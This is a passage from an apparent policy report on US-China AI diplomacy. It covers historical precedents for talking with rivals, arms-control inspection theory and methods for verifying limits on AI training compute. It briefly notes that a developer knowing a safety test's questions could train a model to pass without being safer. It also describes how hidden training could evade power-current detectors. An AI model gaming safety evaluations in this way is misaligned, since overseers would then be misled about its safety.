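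Crawford notes that national courts may grant sovereign immunity to an authority even if their government has only limited contacts with it. Persistent informal relations can also count as evidence of statehood before an international tribunal. These effects could matter to a breakaway territory but would hardly matter to a nuclear power.

A disclaimer of recognition doesn't answer objections to an official's rank, though. When Joe Biden visited Cyprus as vice president in May 2014, he said the United States recognised only one government there, then crossed the dividing line to meet the Turkish Cypriot leader. Ker-Lindsay reports that many Greek Cypriots were outraged anyway, because they thought a visit by someone so senior necessarily raised the breakaway state's standing.

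### The talks in Geneva and Warsaw

The longest test of the legal claim ran from 1955 to 1970, when American and Chinese ambassadors met while the United States recognised the Nationalist government in Taipei as the government of all China. The talks grew out of a dispute over detainees. China had imprisoned about 40 Americans, and the United States was preventing roughly 175 Chinese scientists and students from going home, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. Consular officials discussed the detainees in Geneva, and in July 1955, after a crisis over Nationalist-held islands near the Chinese coast, the two governments agreed to send ambassadors instead. Both governments released the same announcement, which used the name "People's Republic of China" although the United States did not recognise that government.

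The ambassadors held 136 meetings, 73 of them in Geneva and the rest in Warsaw, according to the U.S. State Department's published history. China freed 11 captured American airmen the day before the first meeting. Less than six weeks later the ambassadors announced an agreement on letting civilians return home. They reached no other agreement in Geneva, despite long discussions about renouncing force, relaxing trade restrictions and exchanging journalists. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the whole series of talks made no progress on Taiwan and served only to keep some contact.

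Washington held meetings with Beijing for fifteen years without recognising its government, even unintentionally. The last meeting was in February 1970, and Washington continued to recognise Taipei for almost nine years after that.

The rank of the negotiators caused more trouble. In late 1957 the State Department moved its ambassador to another post and proposed continuing the talks at a lower level. China refused, and the talks lapsed. They had not resumed when China began shelling the Nationalist-held island of Quemoy in August 1958, so the two governments entered that crisis without their direct channel. Nobody can show that the channel would have prevented the shelling. The two governments resumed the talks in Warsaw in September, again with ambassadors. China had been willing to lose the channel over the American negotiator's rank, and Washington gave way once it needed the channel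 more.

Holding the talks with Beijing at ambassador level was a modest concession. The Diplomat's *Back to Diplomacy* (2022) argues that preparing for the talks forced the State Department to keep rethinking how to deal with China, which may have been more valuable than anything agreed at them.

### Parity with the Soviet Union

The United States had legally recognized the Soviet Union in 1933. In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union wanted Washington to treat it as an equal. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told a party congress in 1971 that no significant question could be settled without the Soviet Union or against it. Talks on strategic weapons, which only the two superpowers attended, were the most visible confirmation of that equal status.

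President Lyndon Johnson was about to announce arms talks with Moscow in August 1968 when Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and he called them off. The talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969 under Nixon. The delay of about fifteen months was a clear way to condemn the invasion, but Soviet troops stayed in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet missile force kept growing.

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their land-based and submarine-based missile launchers for five years, at about 2,360 on the Soviet side and 1,710 on the American side. They also signed a treaty limiting missile defences. The freeze did not cover bombers, in which the Americans were far ahead. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a separate statement of principles that based relations on equality and rejected attempts to gain an advantage at the other's expense. Moscow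 got written recognition of parity, and the freeze stopped the Soviet launcher force from growing at a time when the United States had no plans to add launchers of its own.

Equality soon became an American demand as well. Senators led by Henry Jackson objected to the higher Soviet totals, and Congress asked that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits. The next treaty, signed in 1979, set the same ceiling for both countries, so parity now restrained Moscow as well as giving it status.

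After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put the new treaty aside, and he restricted grain sales to the Soviets. Years of negotiating with Moscow did not stop him from punishing it. But he couldn't withdraw parity, because it came from the Soviet arsenal. Critics of the talks argued that equal status had encouraged Moscow to intervene in places such as Angola and Ethiopia. That is possible, although a Soviet government with the same missiles and transport aircraft might have intervened without any signed statement.

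### Singapore, 2018

North Korea is a harder case for the view that recognizing a rival's rank is harmless. Its leaders had wanted for decades to meet a sitting American president, and Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore on 12 June 2018, in front of a row of alternating American and North Korean flags. Kim gained rank but not legal recognition, because the meeting did not establish diplomatic relations.

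Kim had already made some concessions. In April he announced a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests, and in May he released three American detainees. In Singapore he signed a short statement promising to work towards the complete denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula, but it included no dates, definitions or inspections. He later handed over 55 boxes of remains from the Korean War. Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea.

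Both sides ended their halts in 2022, when the two allies resumed large field training and Kim launched long-range missiles again, but nobody could undo the meeting. Xi Jinping, who had never met Kim before, received him in Beijing in March 2018, less than three weeks after Trump accepted Kim's invitation. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, met him the following year. Beijing had other reasons to take an interest, since Kim had tested a far more powerful bomb and a missile capable of reaching the United States in 2017. Still, the timing suggests that Trump's acceptance made other leaders more interested in dealing with Kim before he had signed anything.

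Trump's main mistake was probably meeting Kim before officials had settled what North Korea would give up. A meeting with the president was the most valuable mark of status that Washington could offer. In Hanoi in February 2019, the two leaders found that they were far apart on sanctions and weapons, and Trump left without a deal. Meeting Kim had not obliged him to accept a bad deal, but he could no longer offer a first meeting in return for concessions.

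### The invitation to Bletchley Park

Britain recognised the People's Republic in 1950, so legal recognition was not at issue when it invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The argument was about China's rank and conduct, and it came just after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. LBC's *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023) attributed the invitation to China's "status as a technology superpower", and Foreign Secretary James Cleverly defended it on similar grounds.

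Most of the opposition came from the governing Conservative Party. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, asking him to withdraw the invitation. She said the Chinese state had used technology to oppress millions and regarded AI as a means of control, The Independent reported. She also thought "no reasonable person" would expect China to keep to anything agreed at the summit. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) adds that she wanted Britain to work with its allies. Other Conservative MPs, including the former party leader Iain Duncan Smith, were uneasy about the government's wider approach to Beijing. Downing Street replied that Britain "must be in the room" with China, according to LBC's *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*.

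China sent academics led by a vice minister of science and technology to the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and it signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States. The signatories resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on the safety of frontier models, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said that those who had opposed inviting China and those who had thought agreement with it impossible "were wrong".

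He was right about the signature, but the declaration required too little to test Truss's prediction about compliance. The speech also shows that Sunak limited what he offered China. China joined the general statement on risks, but a separate arrangement to test new models before release was only for "like-minded governments" and companies.

The summit also did not stop Britain from criticizing Chinese conduct. In March 2024, less than five months later, the government publicly blamed hackers linked to the Chinese state for a breach of the Electoral Commission and imposed sanctions on two people and a company.

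### A network of institutes without China

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed voluntary safety commitments, but China was not among the governments that promised to build a network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. Before the network's first meeting, IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) still discussed Chinese membership as a possibility.

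The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) names Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States as members. China was not a formal member, but individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings.

It is unclear why China was absent. DigiChina reports private speculation that its bureaucracy had moved too slowly to create an institute, that the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or that Beijing feared announcing an institute and then not being invited. The lack of an institute probably mattered, but it can't have been an absolute bar, since the mission statement also admits "government mandated offices". If Beijing did fear a snub, it was avoiding a loss of rank, much as it had in 1957.

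A Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared by early February 2025, eleven weeks after the launch and just before the Paris summit. It is a consortium of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. At first it had no announced director, and its website was only in English. It described its purpose as representing China in dialogue with similar institutions abroad, and the programme in Paris billed it as the Chinese equivalent of a safety institute. This suggests that Beijing set it up at least partly to give foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart.

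China remains outside the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members adopted that name in December 2025, and Britain became the network's coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) pointed out that the new name drops the word "safety". The same ten members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance on good testing practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

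Excluding China may well have made it easier for the ten members to discuss sensitive test methods. It has given them no leverage so far, because they never publicly said what China would have to do to join.

### Equal treatment and "AI superpowers"

Chinese officials and scholars ask for equality in almost every statement about AI talks. In September 2026 Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, described the new dialogue as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", in the words of Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

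Cai Cuihong, who studies AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes some of what the demand would mean in practice. In an article on the university's website, she writes that China will not accept "being folded passively" into systems of risk assessment, technology review or compliance that are "defined unilaterally by the US". *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that she wants both sides to exchange incident reports and methods for evaluating models. Her objection would apply if Chinese developers had to pass American tests but American developers did not have to pass Chinese ones, however good the American tests were.

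Beijing has done less than it could to correct this. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University, who is not a critic of the talks, points out that China had published no clear agenda for the dialogue and so left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. Washington has meanwhile tried to set the vocabulary. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Guo was still saying "AI" a few days later.

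Washington has readily acknowledged China's high rank in AI. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" (ChinaFile, *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, 2026). He also called the United States "the undisputed leader in the world" on AI, Semafor reported, so he recognized China as one of two superpowers without treating it as an equal. Within days, Guo accepted this recognition and described the countries as "leading AI powers" (Zhu, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, 2026).

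Washington gave up very little with the phrase. Chinese companies build models close to the American frontier, as is well known in the industry. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he would be "very wary" of the dialogue, but he was worried about untrustworthiness and the theft of intellectual property, not about China's prestige. The United States has also kept up its pressure over Chinese conduct, with the distillation charges in September and the chip rule in November.

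Leaders' summits may do more to raise a rival's standing. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) reports analysts' view that Xi strengthened his international standing through his three meetings with Trump in 2026. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, said the United States had strategically "gained nothing". But much of Xi's gain in standing came from hosting a wider summit and a first three-way meeting with Putin, and little came from AI. Xi also honoured Trump, breaking nearly five decades of precedent to greet him at the airport, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump called the gesture a big win.

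### When recognition costs something

Granting recognition is a real drawback when the rival could not easily get it elsewhere, when the giver grants it before getting anything in return, or when someone else loses by it. Singapore came close to meeting the first two conditions. In AI, the third is more likely to matter. A club of two superpowers lowers the rank of every other country, including American allies that make essential chips and equipment. China has a similar problem because it claims to speak for developing countries. When a reporter asked Guo in September whether the dialogue meant that Beijing had moved towards the American model of AI governance, he replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Cai also warns against letting a few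 technological powers form a closed club.

Legal recognition could become an issue again because of Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's most advanced AI chips. Any scheme to track those chips would work better with Taipei's help. By Crawford's account, Taiwan's officials could attend multilateral talks without anyone recognising Taiwan as a state, but Beijing would probably object anyway. The Asia-Pacific forum that met in Shenzhen in November has long handled this problem by admitting Taiwan under the name "Chinese Taipei".

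In talks between Washington and Beijing, the United States mostly gives up little by recognizing China's rank. Chinese officials value the recognition, China already has that rank, and Washington can grant the recognition in small steps, through meetings of technical staff, then ministers, then presidents. Washington would do well to save a leader's personal attention for results that officials have already prepared.

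Withholding recognition gives leverage only if the rival wants it, can't get it from others and knows what it would have to do in return. Johnson's cancellation in 1968 set no condition that the rival could realistically meet, and neither did the institutes' network. *Diplomatic Sanctions as a U.S. Foreign Policy Tool* (Maller, 2010) argues that isolating a regime to delegitimise it has substantial drawbacks, contrary to a common belief that it has few. China can also find standing elsewhere. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai, grew from 29 members to 38 by August 2026.

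## What each side learns from talks, and whether limits can be verified

A meeting passes information in both directions. A government that stays away protects its own secrets but learns less about the other side's, and it can't know in advance whether the secrets it protects are worth more than what it would have learned.

### What a refuser gives up

In *Diplomacy Derailed*, political scientist Tara Maller (2010) argues that the United States can lose intelligence, communication and influence when it cuts ties with a hostile government. She calls the practice diplomatic sanctions, which she defines as cutting formal ties with a country, or reducing them well below the normal level, for foreign policy reasons. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Diplomatic sanctions* uses her definition.

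She also argues that isolation can weaken economic sanctions, although people usually expect it to reinforce them. Sanctions are a conditional threat, so the target has to know what would end them and believe that they would then be lifted. The state imposing them has to know whom they are hurting and who could change the target's policy. All of this is harder without diplomats in the target country.

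In her doctoral research, Maller asked whether diplomatic sanctions make a target more or less likely to comply with American demands. This is difficult to answer from the historical record because Washington tends to cut ties with the governments it finds most hostile, and those governments would be less likely to comply anyway. The Holocaust Museum also found only limited evidence on what makes diplomatic sanctions effective in preventing mass atrocities. Maller's point about lost information is easier to accept than her claim about economic sanctions, because it doesn't depend on knowing what a target would otherwise have done.

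Sudan, one of the countries whose isolation Maller wanted policymakers to reconsider, shows how the loss can matter. The United States withdrew its diplomats from Khartoum in early 1996. In August 1998 it destroyed a pharmaceutical factory there with cruise missiles, saying the plant had links to chemical weapons and to Osama bin Laden. The evidence remains disputed, and officials later admitted they hadn't known that the factory made ordinary medicines. Diplomats in Khartoum could easily have learned this, though they might not have prevented the strike.

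In July 2026 former American officials made a similar case for AI talks. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". Chu also asked how Washington could understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them, if it shut itself out. A Chinese official who read that remark would have good reason to say less at the next meeting.

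Washington can learn a lot about Chinese AI without talks, because Chinese companies release many of their models openly and anyone can test them. Talks are more useful for finding out what officials fear, who makes decisions and whether a warning would reach them. Even at the disappointing Geneva meeting of 2024, the Americans learned that Beijing had given the subject to diplomats whose priority was chips. But talks aren't always informative. After the 2023 nuclear round, for example, Americans said they had learned nothing new.

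Contact can also correct an outdated view of a rival. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer 2026, Carnegie Endowment) reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has since developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to his company's. An American official who still judged China by its delegation to Geneva would underestimate how seriously some Chinese scientists now take these risks.

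### What talks can expose

Even a conversation about safety can help a rival. Developers test a model by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, which they call red teaming. A record of the prompts that worked would show a rival how to attack the model. A detailed biology test might reveal which steps specialists consider hardest in making a pathogen. A developer that knows the exact questions in a safety test can train a model to pass without making it any safer.

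Singer proposes to deal with this by limiting what the two governments share. They could discuss how to organise red teams, but not how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data. They also wouldn't share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the danger. He wants American officials to prepare with AI companies so that nobody reveals intellectual property by accident, while remembering that the companies have their own interests. He also rejects trading chips for safety promises.

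These limits would keep out most of the harmful material but make the exchange less informative. Someone could learn how a Chinese laboratory organises its red team and still know little about whether a particular Chinese model is safe. The United States also has more to lose from a frank exchange because its models are ahead, by about eight months according to the Institute for Progress (IFP) in August 2026. But IFP also reports that AI companies can't currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A careful discussion of testing methods would give Beijing much less than such a theft would.

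### Why states rarely accept inspection

A binding limit would require far more disclosure than dialogue does. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control, because inspectors see more than they came to check and the inspecting state can use the extra information to its advantage. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state could remove this fear by giving its rival enough access, but that states seldom do because of what else the rival would learn.

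In their model, state A inspects state B, which might secretly arm. An agreement has to meet two conditions. First, A must be likely enough to detect cheating that B doesn't try it. The lowest detection probability that achieves this is the transparency threshold. Second, inspections mustn't reveal so much that A would rather break the agreement and use what it has learned. The highest level of openness at which A still complies is the security threshold. An agreement that relies on inspections is possible only if the transparency threshold is no higher than the security threshold.

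In a simplified example, an agreement is worth 10 to each side if both comply. If B cheats undetected, it gets 30. If A catches B cheating, the agreement collapses and B gets 5. When A detects cheating with probability τ, B gets 30 − 25τ on average by cheating. The transparency threshold is τ = 0.8, where cheating gives B an average of 10, the same as complying.

A also learns more of B's other secrets when inspections are more thorough. Suppose first that few secrets lie near the sites A inspects, and that A could get 1 + 10τ by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it has seen. A keeps the agreement as long as τ is no more than 0.9. Any inspection scheme that detects cheating with probability between 0.8 and 0.9 would therefore satisfy both states.

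Now suppose B keeps valuable secrets in the same buildings, so A could get 1 + 15τ. The security threshold drops to 0.6, below the 0.8 needed to deter cheating, so no inspection scheme works.

| Detection probability | B's payoff from cheating | A's payoff from exploiting inspections, few secrets nearby | A's payoff from exploiting inspections, many secrets nearby |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 15 | 7 | 10 |
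| 0.8 | 10 | 9 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 10 | 14.5 |

Each state gets 10 by keeping the agreement, so the agreement works only where B would get no more than 10 by cheating and A would get no more than 10 by exploiting what it knows. No row in the last column meets both conditions. Dividing the total of 20 differently wouldn't help there, because giving B a larger share would make B less tempted to cheat but A more tempted to exploit what it knows.

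There are two ways to solve this problem. The first is for A to detect cheating from outside, since it needs no inspectors if it can do this well enough. According to Coe and Vaynman, this is why the great powers managed to limit large warships between the world wars but not armies or aircraft. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise froze the number of their missile launchers in 1972 because each could count the other's from satellites. The second is to find a method of inspection that reveals less.

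Coe and Vaynman think the failure of inspections in Iraq contributed to the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed Washington would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could never reassure the outside world. Some scholars they cite consider domestic politics a greater obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks can block agreements because inspections strict enough to satisfy them usually reveal too much.

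On this theory, AI looks like a hard case. Inspections must be more intrusive when a military capability closely resembles a civilian one, and they are more dangerous when they could expose secrets. The same chips can train a military model or run a customer-service chatbot, and data centres hold both trade secrets and private data. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the wider dilemma for states, which want to curb competition over a military technology without giving up its civilian uses.

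### Whether anyone could verify limits on AI

Some opponents of talks think AI agreements would fail because there is nothing useful to inspect. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that one model can write a legal brief, a phishing email and a protein design on the same day without any visible change, and conclude that verification against a hostile government is almost impossible. They think Washington should simply deny China chips and chipmaking tools. According to a note at the end of the paper, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part containing this argument.

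They are right that limits on how people use a finished model would be very hard to check. This applies to a promise not to use AI for phishing, and to the understanding on human involvement in military operations that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting. But training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips running for months, and most verification proposals concentrate on this stage. Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, denying chips to China, also depends on knowing where chips go. They acknowledge that smugglers and cloud services already get around export controls, so denying chips has some of the same problems as counting them.

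*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that a data centre is doing the work its owner declared, and that nobody is running a large undeclared project elsewhere. The paper describes six largely independent ways to do this, which use features inside chips, devices attached to them, or people. Other researchers have added ways to count chips and guard buildings.

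| Method | What it could detect | State by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registers and location checks | Smuggled or undeclared chips | Senators were considering chip tracking |
| Cameras and guarded entrances | Chips that someone adds, removes or swaps | The equipment is ordinary, but would need joint control |
| Security features inside chips | Which programs a chip has run | Basic versions are common, but not secure enough for a treaty |
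| Limits on traffic between servers | Large training runs on chips meant for serving customers | Prototype on two servers |
| Power or current sensors | Training hidden among permitted work | Test on one chip |
| Network taps and repeated calculations | Work that differs from the owner's declaration | Prototype taps, but no complete system under attack testing |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | False declarations and hidden sites | Little new technology needed, but effectiveness uncertain |

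Verification naturally starts with counting chips, since every other check covers only the chips inspectors know about. The remote-access rule of November 2026 requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China and some other countries to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). As an American export control, the rule gives Beijing no assurance about American chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have an international body track chips and check how their owners use them.

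Inspectors could then watch the buildings. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) propose that both sides jointly monitor everything entering and leaving a data centre and point cameras at the chips inside. They think this could be ready within two years and cite the START nuclear treaty as a precedent. This would show that the chips are still there, but not what they are calculating.

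One way to learn more is to limit the traffic between servers. During training, copies of a model on different servers repeatedly exchange corrections so that they all learn the same thing. Each copy can work alone when the finished model answers users, which engineers call inference. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested two servers with two chips each and found that training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between them, while inference sent about 10 kilobytes per second, roughly 100,000 times less. They found that a cap of 1 megabyte per second would stop a training run from finishing in a reasonable time. Image generation, the heaviest permitted use they tried, peaked at about 0.7 megabytes per second.

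The cap also remained effective against even a low-communication training method that cut total traffic by about 99 percent. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their setup was unrealistic in several ways. Even an honest operator would exceed the cap each time it loaded a model, and better training methods for distant servers could eventually make the cap useless.

Another approach is to measure the electric current supplied to a chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power cable of a single advanced chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Earlier researchers had taught software to recognise training from labelled examples. This worked well, but the detection rate sometimes fell below half when an operator disguised the training in an unfamiliar way. Kimpson instead taught the software only what permitted work looks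 like and had it flag everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The weak point is the recording of permitted work that the software learns from. Kimpson used 340 five-second samples to set the alarm level. When 18 samples of training were added to them, the software completely missed one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. An inspector would therefore have to control the chip while making the recording, which means more access and more exposure. The test also used a tiny model and an operator who didn't adapt to the detector.

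The most thorough proposals record what goes into and out of a group of chips, then repeat part of the work to see whether the results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device to do the recording. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a scheme in which the operator commits to its records in advance. A computer that both sides trust repeats a random sample of the work and then wipes its memory, and the inspecting country receives only signed digital fingerprints. In the earlier example, this would be like moving from the last column of the table to the one before it, because inspectors would catch as much cheating but learn fewer secrets.

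Verification methods that rely on people need less development. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes almost ready to use, though their value depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. A whistleblower would also face very different risks in Beijing and San Francisco. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, proposes an inspectorate modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. It warns that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures, while chemical weapons inspectors have largely kept theirs since 1997.

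None of this is ready to support a treaty. IFP reports that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification of AI. It thinks governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which independent specialists will try to defeat a complete system on 16 chips. The company says the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack".

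Forecasts for the next few years differ mainly in how much effort they assume. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technical methods and expect a determined cheater to get around them until researchers make much more progress.

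Talks can still be useful before verification tools exist. An emergency line or an exchange on testing needs no verification. Neither government would trust a monitoring device that the other had designed alone, so they would have to work on the technology together at some point. IFP wants Washington to use the present dialogue to discuss which methods each side might accept. Scholars from both countries have begun this work unofficially, and their paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), explores what such cooperation could and couldn't achieve.

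### The Soviet test moratorium of 1985–1987

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and he invited the United States to join. American officials refused, partly because they said nobody could verify the halt, and a private group then went to the Soviet Union to try to verify it.

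President Ronald Reagan's administration declined. It said the Soviets had just completed a busy series of tests, American weapons still needed testing, and existing methods couldn't reliably detect small underground explosions. It also said Moscow had probably broken the 150-kiloton limit in a 1974 treaty that neither country had ratified. Reagan instead invited Soviet experts to measure an American explosion in Nevada, and Moscow turned him down. Gorbachev extended the pause several times, to almost nineteen months. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in that time.

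In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's test site. Thomas Cochran, a physicist, led the project for the NRDC. His main partner was Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Academy who advised Gorbachev. The agreement was unofficial, but the Academy could not have let foreign instruments into such a sensitive region without the Soviet leadership's approval. In July American seismologists began recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site, and later added two more stations.

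On 8 August, a month after the first instruments arrived, the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for American tests above one kiloton for a year, provided the Soviets also refrained and accepted monitoring on their territory. Supporters could now point to Karkaralinsk as evidence that Moscow might accept. But support for a ban predated the stations, and the House had voted 268 to 148 in February to urge new test-ban talks. The Senate didn't back a binding cut-off. In October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik, House leaders dropped it in exchange for Reagan's promise to seek approval of two older testing treaties and then negotiate further limits.

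The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after another American test. Official talks on nuclear testing opened in Geneva that November. In 1988 each government let the other's specialists measure an explosion at its own test site. In 1990 the two presidents signed new verification rules, and the 1974 treaty came into force. The NRDC project probably made these steps easier by showing that such visits were possible. But relations were improving generally, and the governments might well have taken the same steps without it.

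The stations showed that the Soviet government would admit American scientists and equipment to a closed area, which many people in Washington had doubted. They also produced useful data on how well the region's hard rock carries vibrations from small explosions. But they didn't establish whether the Soviet Union was complying with the pause. They had no Soviet tests to record during it, and once testing resumed the Americans had to switch off their instruments during explosions. Three stations also couldn't rule out a secret test elsewhere, or one muffled by a large underground cavity.

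Better instruments also could not have answered Reagan's other objection, that the United States needed to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. His refusal succeeded in protecting the testing programme. But by stressing verification, his administration gave its opponents a claim they could investigate themselves, and it nearly lost control of the policy to Congress.

AI researchers can't simply copy the NRDC. A large underground explosion shakes instruments thousands of kilometres away, so other countries can record it without permission. The recording shows roughly where the explosion happened and how big it was, but very little about the bomb's design. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, seismic stations improve detection without exposing many secrets. The scientists in Kazakhstan also had decades of research to build on, much of it from Project Vela, a US government programme that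 IFP recommends as a model for AI.

A training run gives off no comparable signal. A satellite can show that a data centre is large and running hot, but only sensors beside the chips or their cables can distinguish training from inference. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests meant the same in 1990 as it had in 1974, but a fixed limit on training compute could weaken quickly. IFP estimates that developers may be cutting the computing needed to train a given model by a factor of ten or more each year, so a limit that blocked a dangerous model one year might allow it the next.

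## Whether a rival can use talks to stall or gain advantage

Inspectors are of little use if the other side never wanted an agreement. A rival may join talks to gain time, publicity or a pause in the pressure on it. A government that suspects this may refuse to attend even if it is not afraid of looking weak.

### What a party gains from talks it wants to fail

In *Words of War* (2025), the political scientist Eric Min calls using talks to stall or gain advantage "insincere negotiation." He argues that talking can change each side's fallback, meaning what it can expect if talks fail or never begin. Most models of war treat the fallback as fixed while diplomats meet. An offer to talk can worsen a government's fallback, since the enemy may see weakness and fight harder. But the government can also improve its fallback by using the time to move troops and supplies, or by making the enemy look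 like the obstacle to peace. If the improvement is large enough, the government gains from talks even when they produce no agreement.

Leaders sometimes refuse talks because they think a rival will use them to stall or gain advantage. During the 1982 Falklands War, Margaret Thatcher told the BBC that Argentina would negotiate "on and on and on" while it became harder for Britain to use force. In October 2022, Ukraine turned down Russia's call for talks and a ceasefire, and Min reports that Russian sources later confirmed Moscow had wanted time to prepare an offensive.

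The United States has also used arms control talks to stall. In the early 1970s, several NATO countries wanted to cut their armies, which would have left the United States with more of the burden of defending Western Europe. Washington proposed negotiating joint reductions with the Warsaw Pact instead. According to Min, both superpowers intended these talks to make little progress, and the allies largely kept up their military spending in the meantime.

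Min thinks outside pressure makes stalling more common. Accepting a mediator's invitation looks less weak than asking for talks, so pressure leads more governments to negotiate, including some with no interest in settling. Stalling is also more likely when each army has won some battles, because both governments can then believe that a pause will help them. After one side has won a long run of battles, the loser has little left to mobilise and gains less from delay, so its offer to talk is more likely to be sincere.

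To test this, Min recorded day by day whether official representatives were exchanging proposals in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. They were doing so on about 17 percent of days. Min counted 189 periods of negotiation, of which 49, or 26 percent, ended the war. When the warring states sought the talks themselves, 34 percent of the periods ended the war, compared with 15 percent when outsiders pressed for them. After 1945, when the United Nations and other bodies made outside pressure stronger, talks took place on 28 percent of days, up from 11 percent before, but Min found that they were a weaker sign of peace. Both before and after 1945, talks were more likely to produce a settlement when recent battles had clearly favoured one side.

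Min then compared the sixty days before and after talks that failed. The fighting usually shifted in favour of the country that was originally attacked, most strongly after the first failed round. He argues that the attacker had chosen when to start the war, and that the pause gave the defender time to catch up. When he picked periods at random, he found no such shift, so the passage of time alone doesn't explain it. But this check can't rule out that defenders refused to settle because they expected reinforcements, and would have done better when those arrived even without talks.

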